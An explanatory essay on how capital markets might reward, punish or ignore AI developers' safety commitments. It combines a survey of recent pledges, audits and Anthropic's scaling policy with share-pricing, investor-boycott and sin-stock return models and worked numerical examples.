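# How investors price AI developers' safety commitments: what capital market evidence predicts

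## How a safety commitment can reach a share price

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer to limit, test or delay its own models, or to let outsiders check them. Most of these promises come from the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Shareholders have an interest in whether the promises are kept, because keeping them can cost money, as when a company holds back a model and gives up sales. Shareholders' reactions matter to AI developers because these companies raise very large sums from investors and pay much of their staff in shares.

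Investors could reward a company for its safety promises, punish it for them, or ignore them. To tell which is happening, we need to know what the promises contain and how they could affect its share price.

### What the developers promise

Testing before release is the most familiar promise. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary pledges to the White House, including internal and external testing of new products. Eight more companies followed in September, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). The US government has since drafted its own vetting procedure for models, but Forlini (2026) reported in August that participation is voluntary and that the White House does not plan to publish the details. Investors therefore cannot look up what a model would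 have to do to pass.

Other promises, most clearly Anthropic's, tie a safeguard or a delay to what a model can do. If a model could significantly help a person with basic scientific training make a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises automatic filters on dangerous requests and controls on which trusted users may bypass them. The promise to delay has weakened. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic commits to delay only models that can automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. It will delay such a model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if it has strong evidence that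 every competitor at that level has contained the risk and its own safeguards are worse. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one careful developer stops alone, the least careful developers set the pace.

Outside audits are a newer kind of commitment. In September 2026 President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Audits can be narrow. Anthropic separately promises a roughly yearly third-party review of its scaling policy, which will check whether the company followed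 its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

Finally, a developer can write a purpose into its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which the law requires to balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus that a US company files before it sells shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of its board. By contrast, Ortutay (2026) noted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that Google's motto "Don't Be Evil", which appeared in its 2004 prospectus, had no legal force. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic, despite its legal status, has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

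For an investor, the important difference between these promises is who can enforce them when they become expensive. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks who can make an AI company miss its revenue target. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. They need explicit approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway.

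### The price of a share

A share is a claim on a company's future payments to its owners. Suppose a share will pay a dividend *D* next year, the dividend will grow at a rate *g* every year after that, and investors require a yearly return *r* for holding it. They discount each payment by the return they could have earned while waiting for it, so the price is

P = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

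which adds up, as long as *r* is larger than *g*, to

P = D/(r − g).

Finance textbooks call this the Gordon growth model. Dividends come out of profits, so investors' profit forecasts affect *D* and *g*. The required return *r* is also the company's cost of capital. If *r* rises while the company's prospects stay the same, the company raises less money from each new share it sells.

A share with a dividend of $3, a required return (*r*) of 8% and dividend growth (*g*) of 5% has a price of 3/0.03, or $100. If the required return rises by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) to 8.01%, the price falls by about 0.33%, to 3/0.0301, or $99.67. The percentage change in price is roughly the change in *r* divided by the gap between *r* and *g*, with the sign reversed. A narrower gap makes the price more sensitive, so with growth of 6%, the same rise in *r* would cut the price by about 0.5%. No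 AI developer will grow at a constant rate forever, and some may pay no dividend for years, so the formula is useful only for estimating the direction and rough size of price changes.

### Two channels

A safety commitment can change the price through the profit channel, by changing expected profits (*D* and *g*), or through the return channel, by changing the return that investors demand (*r*).

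Lost sales are the obvious cost in the profit channel. Sharma's example is a launch that slips after the company has promised delivery to customers and reserved computing capacity. Suppose the slip cuts next year's dividend on the $100 share by a tenth and has no other effect. The owner loses 30 cents a year from now, worth 28 cents today, which is less than the price would move if *r* changed by one basis point. If the delay instead lets rivals take customers for good, and long-run growth drops from 5% to 4.9%, the price falls to $96.77, a loss more than ten times as large. Investors' view of a delay should therefore depend mostly on what they think competitors will do with the time.

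Fewer accidents raise the share price. If there is a small chance *p* each year of a disaster that leaves shareholders with nothing, the price is roughly D/(r − g + p). With a yearly chance of 0.2%, the $100 share is worth about $94, and a promise that credibly halved the chance would raise it to about $97. Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. The formula leaves out any harm to the public beyond that point, so a promise to prevent that harm adds nothing to the price in this model.

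Safety commitments can also affect profits through customers and regulators, and the direction of the effect is hard to predict. Anthropic rejected a condition that would have let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects the dispute might lead other customers to delay or drop purchases. But a bank or hospital might pay more for a supplier with a record of caution. GovAI notes that safety frameworks such as Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company that already does what a new law requires has less to change than rivals that don't.

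In the return channel, a commitment can change the return investors require for holding the share. Investors may accept a lower return from a company whose conduct they like and ask for a higher one from a company whose conduct they dislike. They also require extra return for risk, but only for losses that coincide with losses across the market, because an investor with shares in hundreds of companies loses little from one company's accident. An AI accident could cause such widespread losses if governments responded by restricting the whole industry, so a commitment that made one less likely could lower *r* for every AI company, including those that made no commitment.

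The channels are easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that public benefit status could cause some investors to discount the stock. The discount could reflect taste, but an investor with no feelings about the matter would also pay less if she expected the board to give up profits for the public purpose. Ortutay mentions another objection, that the structure shifts power from shareholders to the board.

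### Reward, punish, ignore

Each of the three possible reactions affects prices and returns differently. The table covers cases where the news surprises investors and they believe the promise.

| Reaction | Price when the news comes out | Expected return afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, through profits | Rises | Same as before |
| Reward, through the required return | Rises | Lower |
| Punish, through profits | Falls | Same as before |
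| Punish, through the required return | Falls | Higher |
| Ignore | No change beyond the market's | Same as before |

Lawyers who study AI companies mostly expect investors to punish costly safety promises. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School argued in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that if safety decisions reduce profits, "the stock price will react" and investors will have reason to pressure the company.

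A rise in price is weak evidence that investors value safety. The halved chance of disaster lifts the $100 share even if every shareholder cares only about money, and so does a promise that wins cautious customers. A company that announces it is holding back a model because the model is too dangerous also reveals that it has built something unusually powerful, and investors may buy for that reason. The same announcement could lower the price if it alerts investors to a danger they had not known about.

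A flat share price is also ambiguous. Suppose that keeping a promise would cost a company 2% of its value and that investors see a one-in-four chance that it will be kept. The price should fall by only 0.5%, which is hard to distinguish from the day's other movements. The price may also stay flat because investors already expected the promise, or because a gain in trust cancels a loss in sales. Testing whether investors ignore safety commitments therefore requires more than one day without a clear price change.

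### How researchers measure a reaction

The expected return is what investors anticipate earning. Researchers can't observe it directly, only the realised return, which is what the share actually earned, and the two can move in opposite directions in the short run. If investors come to like the company behind the $100 share and lower their required return from 8% to 7.9% over one year, the next dividend will be $3.15 and the price at the end of the year will be 3.15/0.029, or $108.62. With the $3 dividend, the owner has earned 11.6% that year, but she can expect only 7.9% from then on. Someone who looked only at that year would conclude that the popular share pays more, although its expected return has fallen.

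Averaging returns over more years makes a small difference between two groups of shares easier to detect, but only slowly. If the gap between their annual returns has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, it takes about 100 years of data to distinguish an average gap of 2 points from zero by the usual test of two standard errors, and about 40,000 years for an average gap of 0.1 points.

Researchers also have to remove the part of a return that compensates investors for ordinary risk, and the remainder is called alpha. For example, if a group of shares typically moves 1.2% when the market moves 1%, and the market beats safe government bills by 6 percentage points a year, the group should beat bills by 7.2 points. If it beats them by 8, its alpha is 0.8 points a year. Most studies also adjust for other known risk factors, such as company size, and an alpha can disappear when researchers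 change which factors they include.

An event study applies the same subtraction to a few days around a piece of news. If the market falls 2% on the day of an announcement, the share with a sensitivity of 1.2 should fall 2.4%. If the share falls only 1%, its abnormal return is +1.4%. This avoids the long wait, but the news has to be a surprise, with a clear date and nothing else important happening to the company at the time. AI commitments often don't meet these conditions. Companies tend to publish safety assessments alongside new models, which also move the price. The September accord has a different problem because several of its six signatories are among the largest companies in the market, so subtracting the market's movement also subtracts part of the accord's effect.

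A company receives money when it sells new securities in the primary market, but not when investors trade existing securities among themselves in the secondary market. When Anthropic listed its stock, the offer price was $83 and the first trade was at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Whoever paid $111.50 paid it to another investor. Refusing to buy in the secondary market therefore affects a company only indirectly, through the price at which it can next sell shares and the value of the shares it gives its staff.

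### Which developers have a share price

Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft have long share price histories, which suit event studies, but AI models are only part of what they sell. If an AI lab made up a twentieth of a company's value and a commitment changed the lab's worth by 4%, the company's share price would move 0.2%, less than the 1% that large companies' shares often move on a day with no news. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026 and has the same problem, since most investors also consider its rockets and satellites.

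Among listed companies, Anthropic comes closest to doing nothing but developing AI. Its shares have traded only since 19 November 2026, and an event study normally needs months of earlier prices to estimate how a share moves with the market. OpenAI is still private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would not rush to list, as Estrada (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, and EconoTimes (2026) reported the new date in *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*. A private company gets a new valuation when it raises money, perhaps months after the last one. That valuation is negotiated and reflects everything that has happened in between, so it cannot isolate the effect of one promise. For long records of how investors treat companies whose conduct they object to, researchers have to use older industries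 such as tobacco, alcohol and coal.

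## What models of investor taste predict

When some investors refuse to hold a company's shares, other investors must hold more of them. They will do so only at a lower price, which gives them a higher expected return. Finance theory included this mechanism by 1987, in a paper that was not about ethics.

### Shares with too few owners

Merton (1987), in *A Simple Model of Capital Market Equilibrium with Incomplete Information*, started from the fact that real investors own only a few of the thousands of shares they could buy. In his model, an investor buys a share only if she knows about the company. A little-known company still needs an owner for every share, so the few investors who know it each end up with a large position. They bear more of the company's own ups and downs than they would like, and they ask for extra return:

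extra return = δ × s² × x × (1 − q)/q

Here δ measures investors' aversion to risk, and s² is the variance of the part of the share's return that does not move with the market. The company makes up a fraction *x* of the market's total value, and a fraction *q* of investors know about it. If all investors know about it, *q* is 1 and the extra return is zero.

Merton gave the example of an imaginary company worth $200 million in a $2 trillion market, with 22,500 shareholders out of 45 million investors. With δ at 2 and s² at 0.08, its owners would require an annual return about 3.2 percentage points higher than if every investor knew of it. The same calculation gives very large premiums for General Electric, Ford and IBM, but Merton dismissed those figures because the shareholder counts missed the many people who held the stock through mutual funds and pension funds. The effect should therefore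 matter most for small companies that institutions ignore.

Investors who refuse to buy a share affect its price in the same way as investors who don't know about it. *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models green investors who will not hold polluters' shares. The remaining investors carry all of the polluters' risk, so the polluters' share prices fall and their cost of capital rises. A polluter cleans up if doing so would hurt it less than the higher cost of capital. With parameters they thought realistic, the three economists found that green investors would need more than 20% of all money before any polluter reformed, and they put the actual share at 10% at most. An AI developer that investors shun for lacking a safety commitment would likewise weigh the higher cost of capital against the cost of making the commitment.

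### A taste for virtue

Few investors exclude companies completely. *Green Tilts* (Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor, 2023) found that even individual mutual funds usually sell only part of their holdings in "brown" companies, which harm the environment. The same economists had already built a model in which investors merely prefer some shares to others.

In that model, Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2019), in *Sustainable Investing in Equilibrium*, give each company a greenness score *g*, which is positive if the company benefits outsiders and negative if it harms them. They set the scale so that the market as a whole scores zero. An investor with a taste for virtue enjoys holding green shares and dislikes holding brown ones, in proportion to *g* and to the strength of her taste, *d*. The return that a share must offer above the safe interest rate is then

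expected excess return = β × μ − (d̄/a) × g

where β is the share's sensitivity to the market, μ is the market's own expected excess return, *a* is investors' risk aversion and d̄ is their average taste, weighted by wealth. The last term is the share's alpha. It is negative for a green company, which therefore has a higher share price and a lower cost of capital than a brown company with the same profits and market risk.

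The average taste d̄ depends on how strong the taste is and how much wealth the investors who share it own. Suppose virtuous investors own a fraction λ of all wealth, and each would give up a riskless return of Δ a year to hold her preferred portfolio instead of the market. Their portfolios should earn 2λΔ less per year than everyone else's. If Δ is 1 percentage point, the gap is 0.2 points when virtuous investors own a tenth of all wealth and 2 points when they own nearly all of it.

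The size of the ESG fund industry is a poor measure of this taste. If all investors had the same strong preference for green companies, prices would fully reflect it and everyone would hold the market. Green companies would have a much lower cost of capital, but there would be no ESG funds. So a lack of funds that screen AI developers for safety wouldn't prove that investors are indifferent to safety.

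In this model, a manager who wants only to maximise the company's market value makes it greener without any pressure from shareholders, because investors pay more for greener companies. An AI developer could adopt a safety commitment for the same reason, but investors in the model pay more for whatever they enjoy holding, which may differ from what prevents harm. *Sustainable Investing*, a later review by Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2024), describes a field experiment by Heeb and colleagues in which experienced investors paid more for sustainable investments, but no more when the investment cut ten times as much carbon. If investors treat AI safety in the same way, a commitment that costs little could raise a developer's market value as much as an expensive one.

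Investors reward a green company less when they are unsure how green it is. The review also covers a model by Avramov, Cheng and Tarelli in which investors see only a rating when they buy and learn later how green the company was. The gap between green and brown returns is generally smaller in that model. Investors have similar trouble judging a safety commitment when the company itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

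Expected returns can also differ for reasons unrelated to taste. If caution raises profits and many investors overlook this, careful companies' shares are underpriced and return more later, which is the opposite of what taste predicts. Investors may also pay more for shares that hold up when something bad happens. Pástor and his co-authors worked this out for climate change, but it could apply to AI accidents. If an accident led governments to restrict only careless developers, a careful developer's shares would protect investors against that event, and they would accept a lower return on them. If governments restricted the whole industry, the careful developer's shares would fall too and offer no such protection.

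### A formula for the size of the effect

*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2021) derives a simple approximation for how much a boycott raises the cost of capital. Suppose shunned shares make up a fraction *V* of the market's value, and investors with a fraction γ of all money refuse to hold them. Every investor values a portfolio at its expected return minus *k* times its variance.

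The investors who don't take part in the boycott own 1 − γ of the money, and together they must hold all the shunned shares. Each therefore puts V/(1 − γ) of her wealth into them, when she would otherwise have held V. The extra holding is

V/(1 − γ) − V = V × γ/(1 − γ).

If V is 27% and γ is 2%, her holding rises from 27% to about 27.55% of her wealth.

An investor who buys extra shunned shares can remove most of the added risk by selling some of her other shares to the boycotters, who want them. This works because the two groups of shares tend to rise and fall together. If the correlation between them is ρ, the sale removes a fraction ρ² of the variance of the extra holding and leaves 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.93 leaves about 13.5% of the variance.

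She needs a higher return to accept the rest. By her own rule, a holding of size *y* with variance s² costs her k × y² × s², so each small addition costs 2k × y × s² per dollar added. The size *y* is the extra holding V × γ/(1 − γ), and s² is the remaining variance, (1 − ρ²) × σ²(shunned). To find 2k, consider an investor who holds the whole market. She does so willingly only if the market risk premium, the extra return that shares offer over safe government bills, equals 2k × σ²(market). So 2k is the market risk premium divided by the market's variance, and the boycott changes the shunned companies' cost of capital by

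change ≈ market risk premium × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²) × σ²(shunned)/σ²(market).

This is Merton's formula in another form. Replacing *q*, the fraction of investors who know the company, with 1 − γ turns (1 − q)/q into γ/(1 − γ). The result is approximate because a boycott also shifts prices and so changes how sensitive each group of shares is to the market, but Berk and van Binsbergen show that this adds very little.

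### The calibration and the index test

For a realistic case, Berk and van Binsbergen took the US shares in a broad FTSE index and treated those missing from its ethically screened version, FTSE4Good, as "dirty". These made up 27% of the market's value and had a correlation of 0.93 with the rest over five years. The market risk premium was 6%, and the two groups of shares were about equally volatile. For γ they used 2%, the fraction of mutual fund money in ESG funds. With these inputs, the boycott raises dirty companies' cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, and the $100 share from the previous section would lose about 15 cents.

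The effect on the cost of capital depends heavily on γ, the share of money with such preferences. Industry groups that promote impact investing have put γ as high as 33%, which would raise the cost of capital by 10.6 basis points. If dirty shares are defined more strictly, as those that no socially conscious mutual fund holds, V falls to 18% and ρ to 0.8, and the effect is 0.79 basis points with γ at 2%. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that socially responsible investors would need over 80% of the market to change the cost of capital by one percentage point, their benchmark for a significant effect. With V at 27% and ρ at 0.93, the required γ in the formula is about 82%.

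They also tested the prediction on share prices, using quarterly returns and FTSE index membership from 2002 to 2021 to measure how prices changed when a company entered or left FTSE4Good. Joining raised a share's price by 24 basis points, which was not significantly different from zero. At the conversion rate for the $100 share, this rise equals a fall of about 0.7 basis points in the cost of capital.

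The test's result fits the theory but does not rule out larger effects from a larger boycott. Van Binsbergen told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, that the biggest fund tracking the index had $12 billion in a US market worth about $50 trillion. That is about 0.02% of the market, so a change in the index by itself moves very little money.

Pástor and his co-authors warn against concluding from this work that divestment never works. With Berk and van Binsbergen's inputs, their own model gives a gap in expected returns between brown and green shares of 0.49 basis points, but the gap rises to 24 basis points if investors with half of all money take part. Investors could also short brown shares as well as refusing to hold them, which would widen the gap. The gap also grows with participation when investors only shift part of their holdings. In one example, green investors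 hold 20 percentage points more in green shares than the market does, and the gap is 1.8 basis points if they make up 5% of investors, 33 if they make up half and 100 if they make up three-quarters.

### What the formula implies for AI developers

No one has measured the inputs for AI developers, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose some investors shun all the large AI developers, including Microsoft and Alphabet, which earn most of their money from other businesses. Together these companies might make up 30% of the market, and their shares might have a correlation of 0.9 with other shares and the same variance as the market. If the investors who shun them hold 2% of invested money, the companies' cost of capital rises by about 0.7 basis points.

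Suppose the same investors shun a single developer worth 2% of the market. Its shares might be three times as volatile as the market, which means nine times the variance, and have a correlation of 0.5 with other shares. Its cost of capital would then rise by about 1.7 basis points. The company is a much smaller part of the market, but its risk is harder to offset with other shares.

| Shunned shares | Money that takes part | Rise in cost of capital | New price of the $100 share |
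|---|---|---|---|
| US shares outside FTSE4Good | 2% | 0.44 basis points | $99.85 |
| US shares outside FTSE4Good | 33% | 10.6 basis points | $96.59 |
| All large AI developers | 2% | 0.7 basis points | $99.77 |
| All large AI developers | 33% | 17 basis points | $94.68 |
| One volatile AI developer | 2% | 1.7 basis points | $99.45 |
| One volatile AI developer | 33% | 40 basis points | $88.26 |

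A company deciding on a safety commitment would compare these losses with the cost of keeping the commitment. If keeping it would cost the single developer 2% of its value, and being shunned by 2% of investors costs 0.55%, the developer has no financial reason to make the commitment. The two costs are equal when about 7% of money shuns the company. That is far below the 80% in Berk and van Binsbergen's headline result, partly because a 2% loss of value corresponds to a change of only 6 basis points in this company's cost of capital, and partly because one volatile company is harder to replace in a portfolio than a quarter of the stock market. The calculation assumes that the boycotters would believe the company's promise and return as soon as it was made.

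### Do other investors step in so easily?

The formula assumes that the remaining investors compare every share with every other share and buy more as soon as the price falls a little. Many investors don't do this. Index funds hold shares in fixed proportions, and other funds have rules about what they may own. Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen argued in 2021 that, for such reasons, money moving in or out of the stock market changes prices much more than standard models allow. If demand for individual shares is similarly unresponsive to price, a boycott should lower prices by more than the formula predicts.

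Economists measure this responsiveness by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which investors increase their holdings when the price falls by 1%. For the single AI developer, the remaining investors must increase their holdings by about 2% and the price falls by 0.55%, which implies an elasticity of about 3.7. For a company with the same volatility and correlation but only 0.01% of the market, the implied elasticity is over 700. If the true elasticity were 1, the price of either company would fall by 2% and its cost of capital would rise by about 6 basis points. The formula's estimates would then be too low by a factor of nearly four for the large developer and several hundred for the small company.

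With an elasticity of 1, a boycott by investors holding a third of all money would cut the $100 share to about $67 and raise the company's cost of capital by 1.5 percentage points. Economists still disagree about how far other investors offset such selling. Those investors may take months to notice that the share is cheap and buy it, in which case the initial price drop would overstate the lasting effect.

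The right value of γ is also uncertain, and an estimate could be too high or too low. Counting only money in ESG funds misses people who avoid AI developers without using a fund. But counting all of that money as a full boycott overstates the pressure, because most funds sell only part of their brown holdings.

### How large the gap would have to be

A rise of a few basis points is small compared with most companies' cost of capital, but the more useful comparison is with the harm that investors want to prevent. Economists usually recommend taxing a company for the harm it does to others. Pedersen, in *Can Sustainable Finance Save the Planet?*, calculates how much investors would have to raise a company's cost of capital to have the same effect as the tax:

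sustainable discount rate = normal rate + (S − τ) × X/v

For carbon, *X* is the company's yearly emissions in tonnes, *S* is the harm done by each tonne, τ is the tax the company pays per tonne, and *v* is the company's value. Pedersen sets *S* at $43 but notes it may be as high as $300. A company worth $10 billion that emits 10 million tonnes a year and pays no carbon tax should face a cost of capital 4.3 percentage points higher than a clean company. Pedersen finds from the expected returns implied by share prices that investors behave as if carbon cost about $4 a tonne, which would raise this company's cost of capital by 0.4 points.

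Pedersen extends the formula to any harm that a company does not pay for by adding one such term for each kind of harm. Suppose an AI developer worth $500 billion runs a yearly risk of one in a thousand of causing $5 trillion of damage to others without having to compensate them. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, or 1% of the company's value, so its cost of capital should be one percentage point higher. If 2% of investors shun the company, its cost of capital rises by only 1.7 basis points, equivalent to a tax of about $83 million a year. By the Berk–van Binsbergen formula, investors with 55% of the money would have to shun it to add the full point. Engineers can estimate carbon emissions fairly well, but nobody can say with any confidence whether the yearly risk of such an AI accident is one in a thousand or one in a million.

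Even a cost-of-capital gap of the right size might increase harm. Hartzmark and Shue argue in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that polluters may pollute more when investors raise their cost of capital and push them towards bankruptcy. Pedersen's calculation treats the higher cost of capital as a tax on harm, but a company short of money may care mostly about earning cash soon. A struggling AI developer might release a model earlier or cut its testing budget.

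### Selling, choosing the best, or voting

Berk and van Binsbergen also object to divestment for a reason that would hold even if prices reacted strongly. Investors who sell because they care about a company's conduct are likely to sell to people who care less, and the buyers get the votes. If the boycott lowers the price, the buyers also earn higher returns. Van Binsbergen gives the extreme case of a share price so low that the chief executive could buy the whole company.

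Investors can also influence a company by threatening to sell. But as *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior* (2023) points out, the threat works only if selling would move the price significantly. A blanket boycott also gives companies no reason to improve, because investors will shun them whatever they do. Alex Edmans, Doron Levit and Jan Schneemeier (2022) therefore argue that it can be better to hold a company in a harmful industry if it has taken steps to reduce the harm. This lets the company grow, which is bad if its business remains harmful, but it gives every company in the industry a reason to improve. Similarly, holding only the AI developers with credible safety commitments gives developers a reason to make them, whereas shunning every developer does not.

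This approach has a drawback for AI. If investors shun one developer and buy its rivals, the remaining investors can offset the shunned company's risk by selling some of their shares in those rivals, whose prices probably move closely with its own. If this lifted the effective correlation from 0.5 to 0.8, the formula implies that the shunned company's cost of capital would rise by about 0.8 basis points instead of 1.7.

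Investors could instead keep their shares and vote. Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2022) compared the two strategies in a model and found that voting leads companies to the socially best outcome if most investors care at least a little about others, while selling does not. Suppose that keeping a safety commitment costs a company's shareholders $1 billion and spares outsiders $3 billion of harm. A shareholder with a millionth of the company loses $1,000 if the commitment is kept. If her vote is decisive, even a slight concern for others is enough for her to support it, because everyone else together gains about $2 billion. Selling her shares would have little effect on the company, since someone else would buy them. If most investors are purely selfish, they will outvote her, and selling is then more effective in the model, though neither strategy generally reaches the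 best outcome.

Voting also needs less money than a boycott. If 49% of the votes at a company favour a proposal, investors who buy slightly more than another 1% from its opponents can pass it. But the model assumes that shareholders' votes decide what the company does, which is not true of every AI developer. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes through a special class of shares, so outside shareholders cannot pass a safety proposal that he opposes. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over the board limits shareholders' ability to defend or remove a safety commitment.

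## Returns on sin stocks and polluters

When enough investors refuse to hold a company's shares, the models predict a lower price and a higher expected return. Economists have tested this mostly on alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, whose shares they call sin stocks. Many investors have avoided these companies for decades, and price records for some of them go back to 1926. The sin premium is the extra return, if any, that sin stocks earn over comparable shares.

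### The original finding

Hong and Kacperczyk (2009) argued in *The price of sin* that some investors risk their reputation by holding sin stocks. Pension funds, universities, religious organisations, banks and insurers disclose their holdings and answer to many kinds of people, so protesters can embarrass them. Private individuals can own tobacco shares without anyone knowing, and mutual fund and hedge fund managers earn their fees by buying whatever is cheap.

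The ownership data fit this idea. Hong and Kacperczyk compared US sin stocks with shares of food, soft drink, entertainment, restaurant and hotel companies, which also sell to consumers. From 1980 to 2006, institutions held about 23% of the typical sin company and 28% of a comparable one. Banks, insurers, pension funds and universities accounted for most of the gap, while mutual funds and investment advisers held nearly as much of the sin companies as of the others. An average of 1.3 analysts covered each sin company, compared with 1.7 for the others.

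"The Price of Sin" takes the average monthly return of all sin stocks from 1965 to 2006, weighting each company equally, and subtracts the average return of the comparison shares. It then adjusts for four factors: the overall market, company size, share price relative to accounting value, and momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well. The remaining return, or alpha, was 26 basis points a month, about 3% a year. The standard error was 13 basis points, so the data are compatible with a premium anywhere from zero to about 6% a year.

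Share prices supported the result. Sin stocks were 15–20% cheaper, relative to profits or accounting value, than shares in similar companies. In the growth formula, with a required return of 12% and growth of 4%, a price 17% lower means a required return 1.6 percentage points higher, which Hong and Kacperczyk round to 2. This estimate depends less on luck than one based on realised returns, because a run of good news raises those returns but does not make a share look cheap.

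Tobacco also allowed a rough before-and-after test, since most Americans did not consider smoking harmful until the 1950s and 1960s. Between 1947, when the American Cancer Society warned about smoking, and 1965, when Congress required health warnings on packets, tobacco shares trailed the market by about 3% a year, or some 40% in total. This fits the theory, which predicts that the price falls while investors are leaving and that returns are higher afterwards. But the health news also gave investors a reason to expect lower cigarette sales, so not all of the fall can be attributed to moral avoidance.

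### Small companies and profitable ones

An equally weighted average gives a small casino operator as much influence as Philip Morris, and small companies' shares have historically earned more than large ones'. Hampus Adamsson and Andreas Hoepner therefore weighted each company by its market value. According to a summary by PRI, an investor network that promotes responsible investment, equal weighting reproduced the premium in US data for 2002–2013. With value weighting, US alcohol and tobacco stocks no longer did significantly better than their benchmark, and gambling stocks trailed by 42 basis points.

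Adamsson and Hoepner concluded that the premium was probably an illusion, but their twelve years of returns are too few to rule out a premium of 2 or 3 percentage points a year. A premium concentrated among small companies could also result from investors avoiding the shares. In Merton's formula, the extra return grows with a company's size if the fraction of investors who hold it stays the same, but small companies usually have fewer owners and more volatile shares, which both raise the extra return.

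*Sin Stocks Revisited* (Blitz and Fabozzi, 2017) also weighted companies by value, but explained the premium differently, using two factors that had become standard since the original study. Profitable companies tend to earn higher returns than unprofitable ones, and companies that invest cautiously tend to earn more than those that expand fast. From 1963 to 2016, US alcohol, tobacco and weapons shares had an alpha of 47 basis points a month after adjusting only for the market's movement. Adding profitability and investment made the alpha indistinguishable from zero. The pattern was the same in Europe and worldwide, while Japan had no significant premium to explain.

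On this account, tobacco shares do well for the same reason as shares in other very profitable companies that invest little. Investors who exclude tobacco still give up some return, but they can recover it by buying more of those other companies. The adjustment may remove too much, however. A company whose capital costs more should invest less, so part of the return that the investment factor explains could itself result from investors avoiding the shares.

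The premium reappears with equal weighting, even with both new factors in the model. Han, Li and Onishchenko (2021), in *Shunned Stocks and Market States*, found an alpha of 43 basis points a month for 1963–2018 after adjusting for seven factors. Return patterns usually shrink after publication because traders exploit them, but sin stocks earned alphas of 71 to 85 basis points a month in 2009–2018, depending on the factors. When 2007 and 2008 are included, the alpha drops to 43 basis points and is not statistically significant.

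Han and colleagues attribute sin stocks' strong returns between 2009 and 2018 to the growth of ethical investing, which drove more investors away from these stocks. That explanation has the timing wrong, because investors leaving in those years should have pushed prices down and lowered realised returns over the same period, as in the tobacco case.

Researchers also disagree about which companies count as sin stocks. Most studies pick them by industry code, but *Measuring Business Social Irresponsibility* (Boustanifar and Schwarz, 2023) used textual analysis to score each company's involvement in sin. This method found twice as many sin stocks, and its correlation with the industry-code list was only 0.69. A portfolio that gave more weight to more sinful companies had an alpha of 4% a year.

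| Study | Weight of each company | Adjusted for | Alpha per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Kacperczyk | Equal | Similar industries and four factors | 26 basis points |
| Adamsson and Hoepner | Market value | Company size, within industries too | Not significant |
| Blitz and Fabozzi | Market value | Six factors, including profitability and investment | Not significant |
| Han and colleagues | Equal | Seven factors, including profitability and investment | 43 basis points |
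| Boustanifar and Schwarz | Degree of sin | Six factors | About 33 basis points |

The sin-stock premium is clearest in equal-weighted portfolios and hard to find in value-weighted ones. The value-weighted results are the better guide for AI developers, because most of them are very large.

### Moral avoidance or lawsuits

Even a real premium could be a reward for legal risk. US tobacco companies faced large lawsuits until they settled with state governments in 1997. Investors may have demanded a higher return for that risk, or the outcomes may have been better than investors feared, in which case the high returns were partly luck. When Hong and Kacperczyk left tobacco out, the premium fell from about 29 to 21 basis points a month in a company-by-company comparison. They also found a premium of 21 basis points in Canada and seven European countries, where tobacco companies faced far less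 litigation. Lawsuits therefore seem to explain only a small part of the US premium, although both 21-point estimates are only marginally significant.

Other European evidence suggests a larger role for lawsuits. Blitz and Fabozzi describe a study by Salaber of 18 countries from 1975 to 2006, which found that sin stocks did better where litigation risk was higher. They also did better in Protestant countries, where she judged the aversion to sin to be stronger. Litigation risk and aversion to sin may both help explain the returns.

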